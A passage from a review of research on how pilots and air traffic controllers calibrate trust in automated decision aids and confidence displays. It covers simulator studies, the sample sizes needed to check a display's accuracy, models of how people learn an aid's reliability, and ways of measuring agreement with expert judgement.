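Pilots with only recommendations decided no faster than pilots with continuous support. In the heart attack scenario, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with only recommendations, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Many pilots with both had already picked an airport during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots with only the recommendation had to check it first. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, which took several minutes to handle while the aircraft flew on. It helped least when Hamburg airport closed, because most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing and this one wasn't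 urgent.

A confidence score would probably not have helped the pilots who chose Hanover, because if the aid had computed it from runways, weather and fuel alone, the score would have been high. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had ignored the recommendations and looked for their own options.

### Liking a display and using it well

Pilots' opinions of a display are a poor guide to its effect on their decisions. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared three navigation displays, using eight helicopter pilots in simulated flights around bad weather. None of the displays gave a confidence score. The baseline display showed the helicopter, its targets and the weather. The advisory display added one suggested route. The constraint-based display showed which routes were possible and left the choice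 to the pilot.

Both advanced displays, the constraint-based and the advisory, could handle only routes with at most one turn between targets. The researchers included situations that these displays were not designed for. Pilots found the best solution in 14 of 16 such situations with the baseline display, 14 with the constraint-based display, and only 6 with the advisory display. They still preferred the advisory display, particularly in the situations where they performed worst with it.

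Pilots who are given one clear route notice at once that it saves them the effort of working one out, but they can easily miss a better route that they never looked for. A confidence display could win their approval in the same way, because a high score is a relief whether or not it is accurate. One of Storath's pilots said that a lot of green beside his chosen airport would give him a "good feeling", while another thought the same green could lead to overtrust.

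What pilots say they would do can also differ from what they do. Before the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked four other pilots how they would handle the heart attack on the flight from Tenerife. They said they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, because they preferred to stay in Europe. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. Many had mentioned Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Although the comparison is between different pilots, it is a reason to be careful with interviews about emergencies, including the ones in which pilots refused to calibrate their trust. It is also a reason to be careful with the answers of the 16 of 18 pilots who told Ternus they would like to use the advisory system regularly.

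### What controllers will delegate

Air traffic controllers face a related decision when an assistant offers to do a task for them. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe CODA, a digital assistant for controllers who handle aircraft en route. They held workshops with expert controllers to establish which tasks the assistant may take on, when it may change how much it does, how far ahead it should show its plans, and which explanations are worth giving.

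CODA has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm it. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. CODA chooses the mode based on traffic, workload and estimates of the controller's state, such as fatigue. In every mode, the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart and resolving conflicts, and CODA handles only non-critical support tasks. The screen always shows who is responsible for each task, and explanations are short.

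This approach limits the damage wrong advice can do, so controllers have less need to know how likely the advice is to be wrong. They may reasonably accept an assistant whose reliability is uncertain if its mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. A diversion is neither minor nor easy to reverse, which helps explain why pilots ask for guarantees.

Veyrié and colleagues include communicating uncertainty among the tasks of CODA's interface. In the third mode, an action goes ahead unless the controller objects, so a busy controller may let a bad one through. A low confidence score could draw attention to the actions worth checking. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure whether controllers use it well.

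Explanations don't reliably increase controllers' trust either. Sadler and colleagues cite mixed results on transparency. In one study they cite, by Göritzlehner and others in 2014, making automated advice for resolving conflicts between aircraft more transparent had no effect on trust.

### A score or a better picture of the situation

Storath et al. and Zhang et al. argue that a diversion aid should build situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the aircraft and what is likely to happen next. They want the aid to support pilots throughout the flight instead of presenting an answer at the end. Of Zhang's 32 pilots, 30 said the aid's greatest value was a quick overview of information that they now have to collect from several places. Seventeen were in favour of recommendations, while 11 were against them or unconvinced.

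The evidence against bare recommendations is fairly strong, since they did harm both at Hanover and in the helicopter simulator. The evidence that situation-awareness displays improve decisions is weaker. In the Hanover scenario, more pilots overlooked the traffic with continuous support than with the plain table, and in the helicopter study, the constraint-based display only matched the baseline. The clearest measured benefit of continuous support was speed after the engine failure.

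Operators with situation awareness still need confidence information. A warning of heavy rain on arrival is a forecast and can be wrong. A pilot who sees only a red mark can't tell whether the rain is nearly certain or only possible.

Designers could therefore attach the score to the forecasts instead of to the choice of airport. For example, the aid could show an 80% chance that the crosswind at Hanover will be within limits on arrival. This number refers to something definite, and the pilot can combine it with factors missing from the aid's data, such as traffic. It is also easier to check than a score for the choice itself, because the airline can later compare it with Hanover's weather records, wherever the aircraft lands.

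However, the crew has to combine the separate forecasts, and people are not good at this under pressure. If an airport has to meet five independent conditions and each is 95% likely, all five will hold only 77% of the time, but a row of five high scores would look more reassuring. An overall recommendation with its own score spares the crew this arithmetic, which helps most when time is shortest.

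The timing of the recommendation may matter as much as the choice between the two designs. Some of Zhang's pilots suggested that the aid should withhold its recommendation until they had made their own decision. One compared this to a good captain, who asks for the first officer's opinion before naming an airport because the first officer will usually agree if the captain names one first.

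## How many cases it takes to judge a display

Several of Ternus's pilots said they would need to use the confidence scale for longer to know whether it matched their own judgement. The time needed depends mainly on how wrong the scale is. An operator who uses an aid on every shift can catch a large error in a month or two, but an error of five percentage points can take most of a year. A single pilot will never see enough cases to judge the scale on a decision as rare as a diversion.

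### Telling 90% from 75%, and from 85%

Suppose a display marks some recommendations as 90% confident, and the operator later learns whether each one was right. Even if the 90% is accurate, the share of right recommendations in a small batch varies by chance, so the operator has to decide how far below 90% it must fall before they judge the display inaccurate. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate display (5% significance) and a 20% chance of failing to detect an inaccurate one (80% power).

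The calculation follows the set-up in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. If a band is right at a rate p, the share of right recommendations in n cases varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Call the displayed rate p₀ and the true rate p₁. A sound display has a 5% chance of straying more than 1.96 standard deviations from p₀ in either direction, so the alarm line goes 1.96 standard deviations below p₀. To catch the fault 80% of the time, the same line has to lie 0.84 standard deviations above p₁. Setting the two positions equal and solving for n gives

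n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

For a true rate of 75%, the number of cases needed is (0.588 + 0.364)² / 0.15², or about 41. For 85%, it is (0.588 + 0.300)² / 0.05², or about 316.

| True rate of a band marked 90% | Cases needed | Errors expected if the display is sound | Errors expected at the true rate | Shifts, at two cases a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 41 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
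| 80% | 86 | 9 | 17 | 43 |
| 85% | 316 | 32 | 47 | 158 |
| 88% | 1,856 | 186 | 223 | 928 |

Because the formula squares the gap, small faults take many more cases to find. Someone who works 16 shifts a month would need about six weeks to find the 15-point fault and ten months to find the five-point one. They would also need a written tally, because nobody can tell from memory whether an aid has made 32 mistakes or 47 over ten months.

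An operator who worries only about overconfidence can put the whole 5% risk on the low side, which cuts the numbers to 33 and 253. But the formula assumes the cases are independent, and two recommendations on the same stormy afternoon probably aren't. If the outcomes of two cases in one shift have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement rises from 316 cases to 411, and from 158 shifts to 206.

Diversions are too rare for one pilot to meet this standard. A pilot in Storath's study recalled four or five in twelve years. At that rate, collecting 41 would take more than a century, even if the aid showed 90% confidence in every recommendation. Only pooled operational records could supply enough cases.

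### When errors are very rare

For a band marked 99%, a long run without errors is encouraging, but it takes a very long run to prove much. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the operator needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an operator needs to see 299 correct recommendations in a row. Statisticians approximate this number with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the error rate and gives 300. If one recommendation is wrong, the operator needs 473 cases in total.

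In *Accounting for the Speed-accuracy Trade-off*, NASA researchers Ahumada, Beard and Null derive the general formula for a related problem, how to show that a human operator seldom makes mistakes. They point out that raising confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of cases needed, while making the error limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. They conclude that simulations with people in them can't collect enough data to validate error rates directly.

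They also show how earlier knowledge reduces the number. Someone who already believes, with probability c, that the error rate is below some limit e can count that belief as

N₀ = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − e)

error-free cases. For example, a captain who is 90% sure that an aid is wrong less than 2% of the time starts with a credit of 114 cases and needs only 185 more. This is legitimate if the belief comes from the manufacturer's tests. If it comes from a good sales presentation, the captain has counted 114 cases that never happened.

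### Bands and missing outcomes

The more bands a display has, the fewer cases an operator sees in each. If an aid makes two recommendations a shift and spreads them evenly over four bands, each band gets one case every two shifts, and collecting 316 in one band takes 632 shifts. Testing several bands also raises the chance of a false alarm. If four sound bands are each tested at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one will look faulty. A stricter test that keeps the overall risk near 5% needs 56 cases per band, instead of 41, to detect the 15-point fault.

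Operators can get round this by assuming that the display's errors follow a simple pattern, such as a slight overstatement at every confidence level. They can then use cases marked 80% to help judge cases marked 90%. But this assumption can be badly wrong. In the invented log of 200 advisories, the 80% band was off by two points and the 95% band by thirteen, so an operator who judged the 95% band by the 80% band would have trusted it far too much.

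Rejected advice is a bigger problem, because a captain who lands elsewhere seldom learns how the recommended landing would have turned out. Operators therefore see outcomes mostly for advice that already looked good to them, which makes the aid seem better than it is.

Operators who see outcomes only for the advice they follow can overestimate a display's accuracy. Suppose a band marked 90% is really right 75% of the time. From every 100 recommendations, the operator in the first section's table, who accepted 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, would follow 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. Filtering out some of the wrong advice raises the success rate this operator sees to 86%, which hides much of the display's error. Telling 86% from 90% takes about 425 outcomes, which means about 600 recommendations. If the operator could see every outcome, 41 recommendations would be enough.

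To correct for this, the operator would have to know how often the rejected advice was wrong, and those outcomes are missing. With them, the operator could work out that a well-calibrated 90% band would be right about 95% of the time on accepted advice, and could tell 95% from 86% after fewer than 100 recommendations.

This is much less of a problem for scores attached to forecasts, such as the chance that a crosswind stays within limits. The aid can also make such forecasts on every flight, so cases accumulate far faster than they do for diversions.

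### What students learned from 160 decisions

All of these numbers are for an operator who counts every case and weighs them equally, but people don't learn that way. The best evidence comes from three experiments by Jack Hutchinson and colleagues. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports two of them. The 260 students in the three experiments each made 120 or 160 decisions classifying vessels on a simulated maritime display. For each decision, they chose one of six vessel types, saw an aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

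The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one experiment, it was 90% for half the students and 60% for the rest, then 75% for everyone after 40 decisions. In another, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions, except in a comparison group, where it stayed at 75%. In the third, it began at 90%, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions, and then returned to 90%. The aid gave no confidence score for individual cases, so the students were in effect judging a single band.

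Participants' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but with a lag, and never fully reached it. A period of low reliability also lowered later estimates. The most recent outcome had a strong effect, even though a mistake made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right, because the experimenters had fixed the number of errors in each short block.

### A slow learner and a fast one

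In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) used these estimates to compare several models of learning, after excluding 20 students who didn't seem engaged with the task.

One candidate, the beta-binomial model, describes an ideal record-keeper who believes that the aid's reliability never changes. After R right and W wrong recommendations, the belief is a beta distribution, Beta(p + R, q + W), whose average is

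(p + R) / (p + q + R + W).

The numbers p and q express the operator's starting opinion as counts of imaginary right and wrong cases. An operator who begins with p = 9 and q = 1 and then sees 36 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones has an estimate of 45/50, or 90%. One more error lowers it to 88%. The estimate changes more slowly as the operator sees more cases. If the true rate drops to 75%, the estimate needs 50 more cases to fall halfway to the new rate, and after 400 cases instead of 40 it would need 410.

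The delta rule gives recent cases more weight. After each recommendation, the estimate r moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome:

new r = old r + α × (outcome − old r),

where the outcome is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the learning rate. Old experience fades by the same proportion with every new case, however much of it there is.

The model that fitted best overall runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which is a sign that something may have changed. In the experiment where half the students began with a 90% aid and half with a 60% aid, the 90% group had an average slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.31. Starting both estimates at 90% for illustration (the fitted starting point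 was 78%), the model works like this:

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 | 90% |
| After an error | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 | 87% |
| After another error | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 | 38% |
| After a right recommendation | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 | 85% |

The reported estimate barely changes after one error, drops to 38% after a second in a row, and returns to 85% after a single correct recommendation.

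Two errors in a row are about six times as likely from an aid that is right 75% of the time as from one that is right 90% of the time, so an operator can reasonably take them seriously. But a fall to 38% is far too large. A 90% band that really is right 90% of the time has a 31% chance of producing at least one pair of consecutive errors within 41 cases, so an operator who learns like this will sometimes lose trust in a sound display.

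In the experiments, the students' trust in the aid could recover immediately because they saw the right answer even when they had rejected the aid's. A captain who believes an aid is 38% reliable will probably stop following it, and nothing will raise that estimate if the captain never learns whether the rejected advice was right.

The slow process has the opposite weakness. On its own, it needs about 23 cases to halve the weight of old experience, so it takes several weeks of shifts to register a real change. Yet old cases still lose weight too quickly for it to detect a small fault. When the aid's true reliability is steady, a delta rule's estimate is as precise as a plain average of the last (2 − α)/α cases. For a learning rate of 0.03, that is about 66 cases, which is enough to tell 90% from 75%, but telling 90% from 85% takes 316. More years of use wouldn't help, because earlier cases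 keep losing weight as new ones arrive. Even the lowest average rate in any of the eight groups, 0.01, corresponds to only 199 cases.

The two-speed model had the most support in seven of those eight groups, but individuals varied a lot. For 83% of the students, one of the models fit clearly better than the others. Among these students, the two-speed model fit best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group, and the ideal record-keeper for no more than 9%. In the group whose aid dipped only to 70%, nearly half were best described as never updating their estimates. Other students seemed to keep an estimate until the evidence against it became strong, and then jump to a new one.

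Strickland and colleagues suspect that experienced operators may be closer to this last pattern. People who feel sure of an aid's reliability have little reason to devote attention to reassessing it until something striking happens. The researchers also expect learning to slow or pause when operators are busy with other tasks, which the students were not. Both ideas are speculative, but if they are right, pilots would be slower than students to notice that a display has become slightly worse.

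### Watching for a decline

People can do better when they know what to look for. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 participants used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. Each participant completed 12 scenarios. After at least 60 training trials had shown them how reliable the aid was, they completed 100 more and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable. Its reliability started at 75% or 90% and then stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points.

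Tan and colleagues calculated how large a loss would be needed for a 50% chance that a participant had reported a failure. With the 90% aid, this was 15.7 points after 20 trials, 9.7 after 40 and 4.6 after 100. (The figure for 20 trials is an extrapolation, since no loss in the experiment exceeded ten points.)

The 4.6-point threshold reflects a much lower standard than the 316-case requirement, a 50% chance of detection rather than 80%, and some reports were false. According to the fitted model, a typical participant using the 90% aid would report a failure within 100 trials 55% of the time after a five-point loss and 9% of the time after no loss. Counting errors, with the same rate of false alarms, would detect the loss about 57% of the time. The participants therefore did about as well as they would have by counting errors, but 100 cases are too few to detect a five-point loss reliably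 that way.

With the 75% aid, the threshold after 100 trials was even lower, at 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues think that people are more inclined to dismiss early errors as chance when an aid is highly reliable. But part of the difference comes from false alarms, since a typical participant with the 75% aid would report a failure 31% of the time when nothing had changed. With the 90% aid, reports rose more steeply with the size of the decline, so people were better at telling a real decline from none when the aid had started out more reliable.

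These were very favourable conditions. Unlike an airline pilot, participants could check each result, had only one aid to watch, and knew that their job was to notice a decline.

### How much exposure experiments provide

Most experiments give each participant enough cases to notice large differences in reliability, but not small ones. By the same test as before, 14 cases in a band marked 90% are enough to detect a shortfall of 27 points. Forty cases are enough to detect a shortfall of 15 points, and 100 cases are enough for 9 points.

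The instructor pilots in the icing study flew 28 approaches, or 14 at each confidence level if the two were equally common. That was more than enough, because the aid's accuracy differed so much between the levels that a handful of cases would reveal the gap. Students in the vehicle study saw 100 cases in each band over 200 missions. They could easily tell 90% accuracy from 60%, but if "highly confident" had meant 85% instead of 90%, most of them could not have detected the difference.

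Other experiments rely on wide gaps in reliability. Carter, Loft and Visser (2024), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, showed 98 students 96 periscope images of ships, with an aid that was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Each kind of weather had 32 images, far more than anyone needs to discover that the aid is useless in fog. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory gave 17 active-duty aviators four sessions of simulated multitasking with automation that was 70% or 90% reliable. It takes about 24 cases to tell those rates apart.

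Experimenters have good reason to choose such gaps, since a participant can't learn a subtle difference in an afternoon. But they can infer little from the results about an operator whose display is five points too high. Recruiting more participants doesn't help, because if 200 people see 20 cases each, every participant has only 20 to learn from, even though the researchers have 4,000 to analyse.

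### Telling operators in advance

Operators could avoid much of this work if they were told in advance how reliable the display is. A manufacturer that has tested a confidence band on 400 cases has more evidence about it than most pilots will collect in a career, and can summarize that evidence for them in one sentence. However, people tend to make only partial use of such information.

In the vessel experiment where reliability dipped temporarily, the researchers told students at the start that the aid's past performance indicated 90% reliability. The three groups' fitted starting estimates averaged about 80%. In the experiment with repeated switches, where students were given no such information, the starting estimates averaged about 70%. Telling students about the 90% figure therefore seems to have raised their starting estimates about halfway from 70% to 90%, although this compares different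 experiments. The slider also started at 50% for every rating, which may have lowered the ratings.

A stated reliability below 100% may not persuade people to defer to a system. In *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, Starke and Baber gave 36 people a financial fraud task with a decision aid. They told three groups that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable and told a fourth nothing. Only people who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. It is sensible to check the advice of a system that is wrong one time in ten. With about nine people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a difference between 90% and 80%.

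Information can also change people's attitudes without making them better at the task. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people searched sonar images for mines with a target-recognition system, in return for psychology course credit. The system was right on 83% of images throughout. In one block of 100 images, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine. In another, it raised them on 24% but missed fewer mines. Half the participants were told in advance which false-alarm rate to expect. Nobody received feedback during these blocks.

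The informed participants trusted the system more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine in both blocks, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the system did. But the information did not significantly improve participants' ability to detect mines. After some practice, participants were right on 81% or 82% of images with the system and 84% without it.

The announcement overstated the false alarm rates. It told participants to expect false alarms on 24% (or 12%) of "the trials", but those were percentages of the images without mines. Such images made up half the total, so the true rates were 12% and 6% of all images. Trust rose anyway, and participants could not discover the mistake because they received no feedback.

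It also gave them the wrong kind of number. When the system marks a possible mine, the operator wants to know how often such marks are right. The published counts show that they were right 87% of the time in the low false-alarm block and 79% in the high one. When the system marked nothing, it was right 80% of the time in the low block and 88% in the high one. Knocton and colleagues recommend testing whether the share of alarms that are correct would help people more. Showing that figure would amount to a simple confidence display.

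### Training with feedback

Practice with immediate feedback should teach people how reliable a score is. Parmar (2020) tested this in a Georgia Tech master's thesis, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, using a simulated weather aid for small aircraft. The aid showed the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes, alongside an ordinary NEXRAD radar image. Parmar analysed data from 324 students in four groups. One group had only the radar image, and the other three had aids of low, medium or high accuracy. No one knew in advance how accurate their aid was.

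The students first made 20 training decisions, judging whether a route was safe or choosing the safer of two, and stated their confidence in each. After every decision, radar images showed what the weather had done. They then made four decisions for each of ten new storms, and saw the outcomes only after the fourth. Parmar graded their confidence with the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| | Radar only | Low-accuracy aid | Medium-accuracy aid | High-accuracy aid |
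|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, training | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Students, new storms | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The aid's own score | – | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Every group improved, and those with better aids improved more. The group without an aid gained 0.02, so some of the progress probably came from practice with radar images or from easier storms. Subtracting that 0.02 leaves gains of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 for the groups with aids. Even at the end, the students with aids scored well below the aids themselves. On the single-route decisions, a student could have matched the aid by adopting its probabilities.

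The thesis gives only limited support to the idea that training with feedback shortens learning, because every group had the same training. Parmar reports that students who did well in training also did well later, particularly with the high-accuracy aid, and interprets this as transfer of learning. It could equally mean that some students were better at using probabilities from the start. Performance also fell from the first to the fourth decision within each storm, when no outcomes were available. Parmar suggests that the lack of immediate feedback may explain the drop, but the students also no longer had the moving radar images that preceded the first decision.

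Pilots also took part, but only 21 finished, with two to seven in each group. Their results looked broadly similar to the students', but because the groups were so small, this is very weak evidence that experts learn at the same speed.

A simulator could give pilots more practice than they would ever get from real diversions, and it could show them what would have happened at an airport they rejected. Instructors could include errors from the highest confidence band, so that pilots first encounter such an error in training. But because instructors choose the outcomes, a pilot who sees nine of ten simulated recommendations succeed learns what a 90% success rate feels like but gets no new evidence that the aid's 90% is accurate in service. To judge that, the pilot needs the counts behind the number, such as "358 right out of 400 test cases", and some assurance that the test cases resemble the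 routes the airline flies.

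## Measuring agreement with experienced judgement

Captains who will never see enough outcomes to test a confidence display can still compare it with their own judgement. If it shows high confidence in decisions they find easy and low confidence in those they find hard, they have some reason to think it works. The comparison takes seconds and needs no outcomes, which is probably why experts make it without prompting.

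Controllers judge whole systems in the same way. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked UK controllers to think aloud while they watched two AI agents direct simulated traffic. The screen showed which other aircraft each agent had taken into account, and the controllers compared these with the ones they would have considered. They objected when an agent treated one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a risk, because they considered that speed difference "basically nothing". They were also baffled when it kept steering a flight that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. These findings are preliminary, but they suggest that an agent can be safe and easy to understand and still lose controllers' trust by falling short of their standards.

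Comparing a confidence display with expert judgement can reveal gross faults, such as 95% confidence in a landing when a thunderstorm is over the runway, but it can't show that the display is accurate.

### Why more agreement can mean less help

Suppose a captain and an aid each decide whether to continue to the destination ("go") or divert ("no-go"). The captain is right in 88% of cases and the aid in 82%. With only two options, whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If a is the aid's accuracy, h the captain's and b the share of cases that both get right, the rate of agreement is

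A = 1 − a − h + 2b.

The same two accuracies can produce anything from 70% to 94% agreement. An aid with 94% agreement is wrong every time the captain is wrong, while an aid with 70% agreement is right in all 12 of the cases per 100 that the captain gets wrong. An airline that chose the aid that agreed more with its captains would therefore get the one that can't correct any of their mistakes.

An aid can also disagree with experienced operators because it is wrong more often, so disagreement isn't good in itself either. Telling a valuable disagreement from a harmful one requires finding out who was right.

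### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement can look high when one answer is much more common than the other. The invented counts below cover 200 go or no-go decisions.

| | Captain: go | Captain: no-go |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid: go** | 170 | 10 |
| **Aid: no-go** | 10 | 10 |

The aid and the captain agreed in 180 of 200 cases, or 90%. But an aid that recommended "go" every time would also have agreed with this captain in 180 cases. The real aid recommended "no-go" 20 times, and the captain agreed with only half of those.

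Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance if each kept to their usual mix of answers. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The captain and the aid each choose "go" in 90% of cases and "no-go" in 10%, so p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa would be 1 for perfect agreement and is 0 for the aid that always recommends "go".

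Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If "go" and "no-go" were equally common, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.44, so a kappa from a stormy route isn't comparable with one from a quiet route. Kappa is also imprecise when one answer is rare. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.68. An airline should ask for the kappa and the four counts behind it, which are the number of cases for each combination of the two "go" or "no-go" answers.

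A single figure for all cases also says nothing about the confidence display. For that, the airline has to count agreement separately in each confidence band. The same 200 cases might divide like this:

| Confidence shown | Cases | Both go | Both no-go | Split | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 97 | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| 80% | 60 | 52 | 2 | 6 | 90% |
| 60% | 40 | 21 | 8 | 11 | 73% |

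The captain agrees with the aid less often when the displayed confidence is lower, which many experts would find reassuring. But agreement is higher than the displayed confidence in every band, which is a little suspicious, because even a captain who was never wrong would agree with well-calibrated advice in only 95%, 80% and 60% of cases. Unless the excess is due to chance, either the aid is underconfident or the captain shares some of its errors, and outcome data are needed to tell which.

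The three disagreements in the top confidence band deserve the most attention. If the captain was also sure of the opposite answer, either the captain or the system made a confident mistake, and the airline may learn more from reviewing those three cases than from the other 97.

### When experts disagree with each other

When experts disagree among themselves, no aid can agree with all of them. If 70% of captains would divert in some situation and 30% would continue, an aid can agree with at most 70% of them. Two captains picked at random would agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so an aid that recommends what most captains would do agrees with them more often than they agree with one another. An airline needs to know how often its captains agree before it can judge whether 70% agreement is poor.

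Instructors at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, have a procedure that could supply such a benchmark. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas et al., 2026) adapts the practical exam for trainee controllers so that instructors can grade AI agents on it. An agent controls traffic in three half-hour simulations that its developers haven't seen. Instructors grade skills such as safety and planning on a four-point scale and explain each grade in writing. A certified assessor then decides whether the agent passes, without a fixed pass mark.

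To test the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Carvell and colleagues calculated both consistency, which is high if instructors rank the runs alike, and agreement, which also requires them to give the same grades. An instructor who always marks one grade lower than a colleague is perfectly consistent with that colleague but never agrees. The same distinction matters for confidence, because a captain who is always ten points less sure than the display ranks the cases in the same order but never matches its confidence levels.

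### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Experts don't always agree with themselves. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports an experiment from MUFASA, a European project on automation in air traffic control. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first resolved simulated conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close) by hand. About three weeks later, they worked through the same conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser.

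Half the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. None of it came from an algorithm. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 57% of their colleagues' (145 of 256), and responded about a second faster to their own. Westin uses "strategic conformance" to mean the match between a system's apparent way of solving problems and the operator's. The experiment is good evidence that this match makes advice more acceptable, but it provides no evidence about accuracy, because all the advice would have resolved the conflict and the controllers knew this.

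Traffic had as large an effect as conformance. Controllers accepted 75% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones, possibly because they had less time to evaluate it when they were busy. If acceptance at a control centre rises between January and July, the cause might therefore be heavier summer traffic.

A little inconsistency could explain why controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times. If a controller prefers one of two solutions and picks it 85% of the time, they will repeat an earlier choice only about 75% of the time, although accepting advice isn't quite the same as choosing a solution. Some of the "own" solutions were also averages of a controller's repeated attempts, so a few controllers may have rejected a solution they had never used.

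Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the cause by studying 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each controller solved the same conflict four times in disguised form. Seven always sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one and four always sent it in front, so eleven were consistent by that measure. Only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Whether controllers count as consistent therefore depends on how closely their solutions have to match, and so does whether they agree with an aid. For example, two captains who divert to different airports agree on diverting but not on where to go.

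The five experienced controllers in this group accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so their acceptance revealed almost nothing about whether they agreed with it. Some said in a questionnaire that they had accepted advice without agreeing. The researchers had also told them that some advice came from a controller and some from automation. The solutions were equivalent, but the controllers rated the "human" ones as safer and more like their own. With so few people, this only weakly suggests that an expert who says "that's what I would have done" may be responding partly to the label. Comparing the advice with a record of what the expert would have done is a more reliable way to measure agreement.

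### The MAHALO simulations

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with working AI. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice based on their own habits, advice from a model trained on the group, or advice from a model that ignored controllers' habits and minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. They could accept the advice, modify it or, in Sweden, reject it.

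Controllers' preferences varied by scenario. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice and rated it as closer to their own solutions than the personal advice was. In one Swedish scenario, controllers preferred personal and optimised advice to group advice, and in the other they preferred personal and group advice to optimised advice.

One likely reason is that the personal advice wasn't closely tailored to each controller. Six attempts at each conflict were too few to train a stable model of each controller, so the researchers built the advice from whatever patterns they could find. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far, so there was often no consistent habit for the advice to match.

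The controllers' preferred distance between aircraft seems to have mattered more. The optimised advice was designed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden, where the usual minimum is 5. Controllers whose habits were close to the target generally responded better. In one comparison, they left the advised distance unchanged, while those with different habits altered it by a median of 2.6 miles. But Westin and colleagues made dozens of these comparisons between groups of seven or nine people, so some of the significant results are probably due to chance.

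For a diversion aid, the equivalent might be the fuel a captain likes to have left on landing. A captain who rejects an airport because it leaves too little fuel disagrees with the aid's safety margin, but may accept its confidence. A log that records only "rejected" doesn't distinguish disagreement with the margin from disagreement with the confidence.

Designers could exploit conformance to win acceptance. In a study of the Swedish controllers, Westin and colleagues suggest that a new aid could start by imitating the operator and gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows. This might work, but Westin also warns that such systems can affect trust regardless of how well they perform. Operators who judge an aid by whether it agrees with them will approve of one that imitates them, even if it copies their mistakes.

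### Before the advice, after it, or without it

The timing of the expert's judgement determines what an agreement figure means.

| Procedure | What agreement measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
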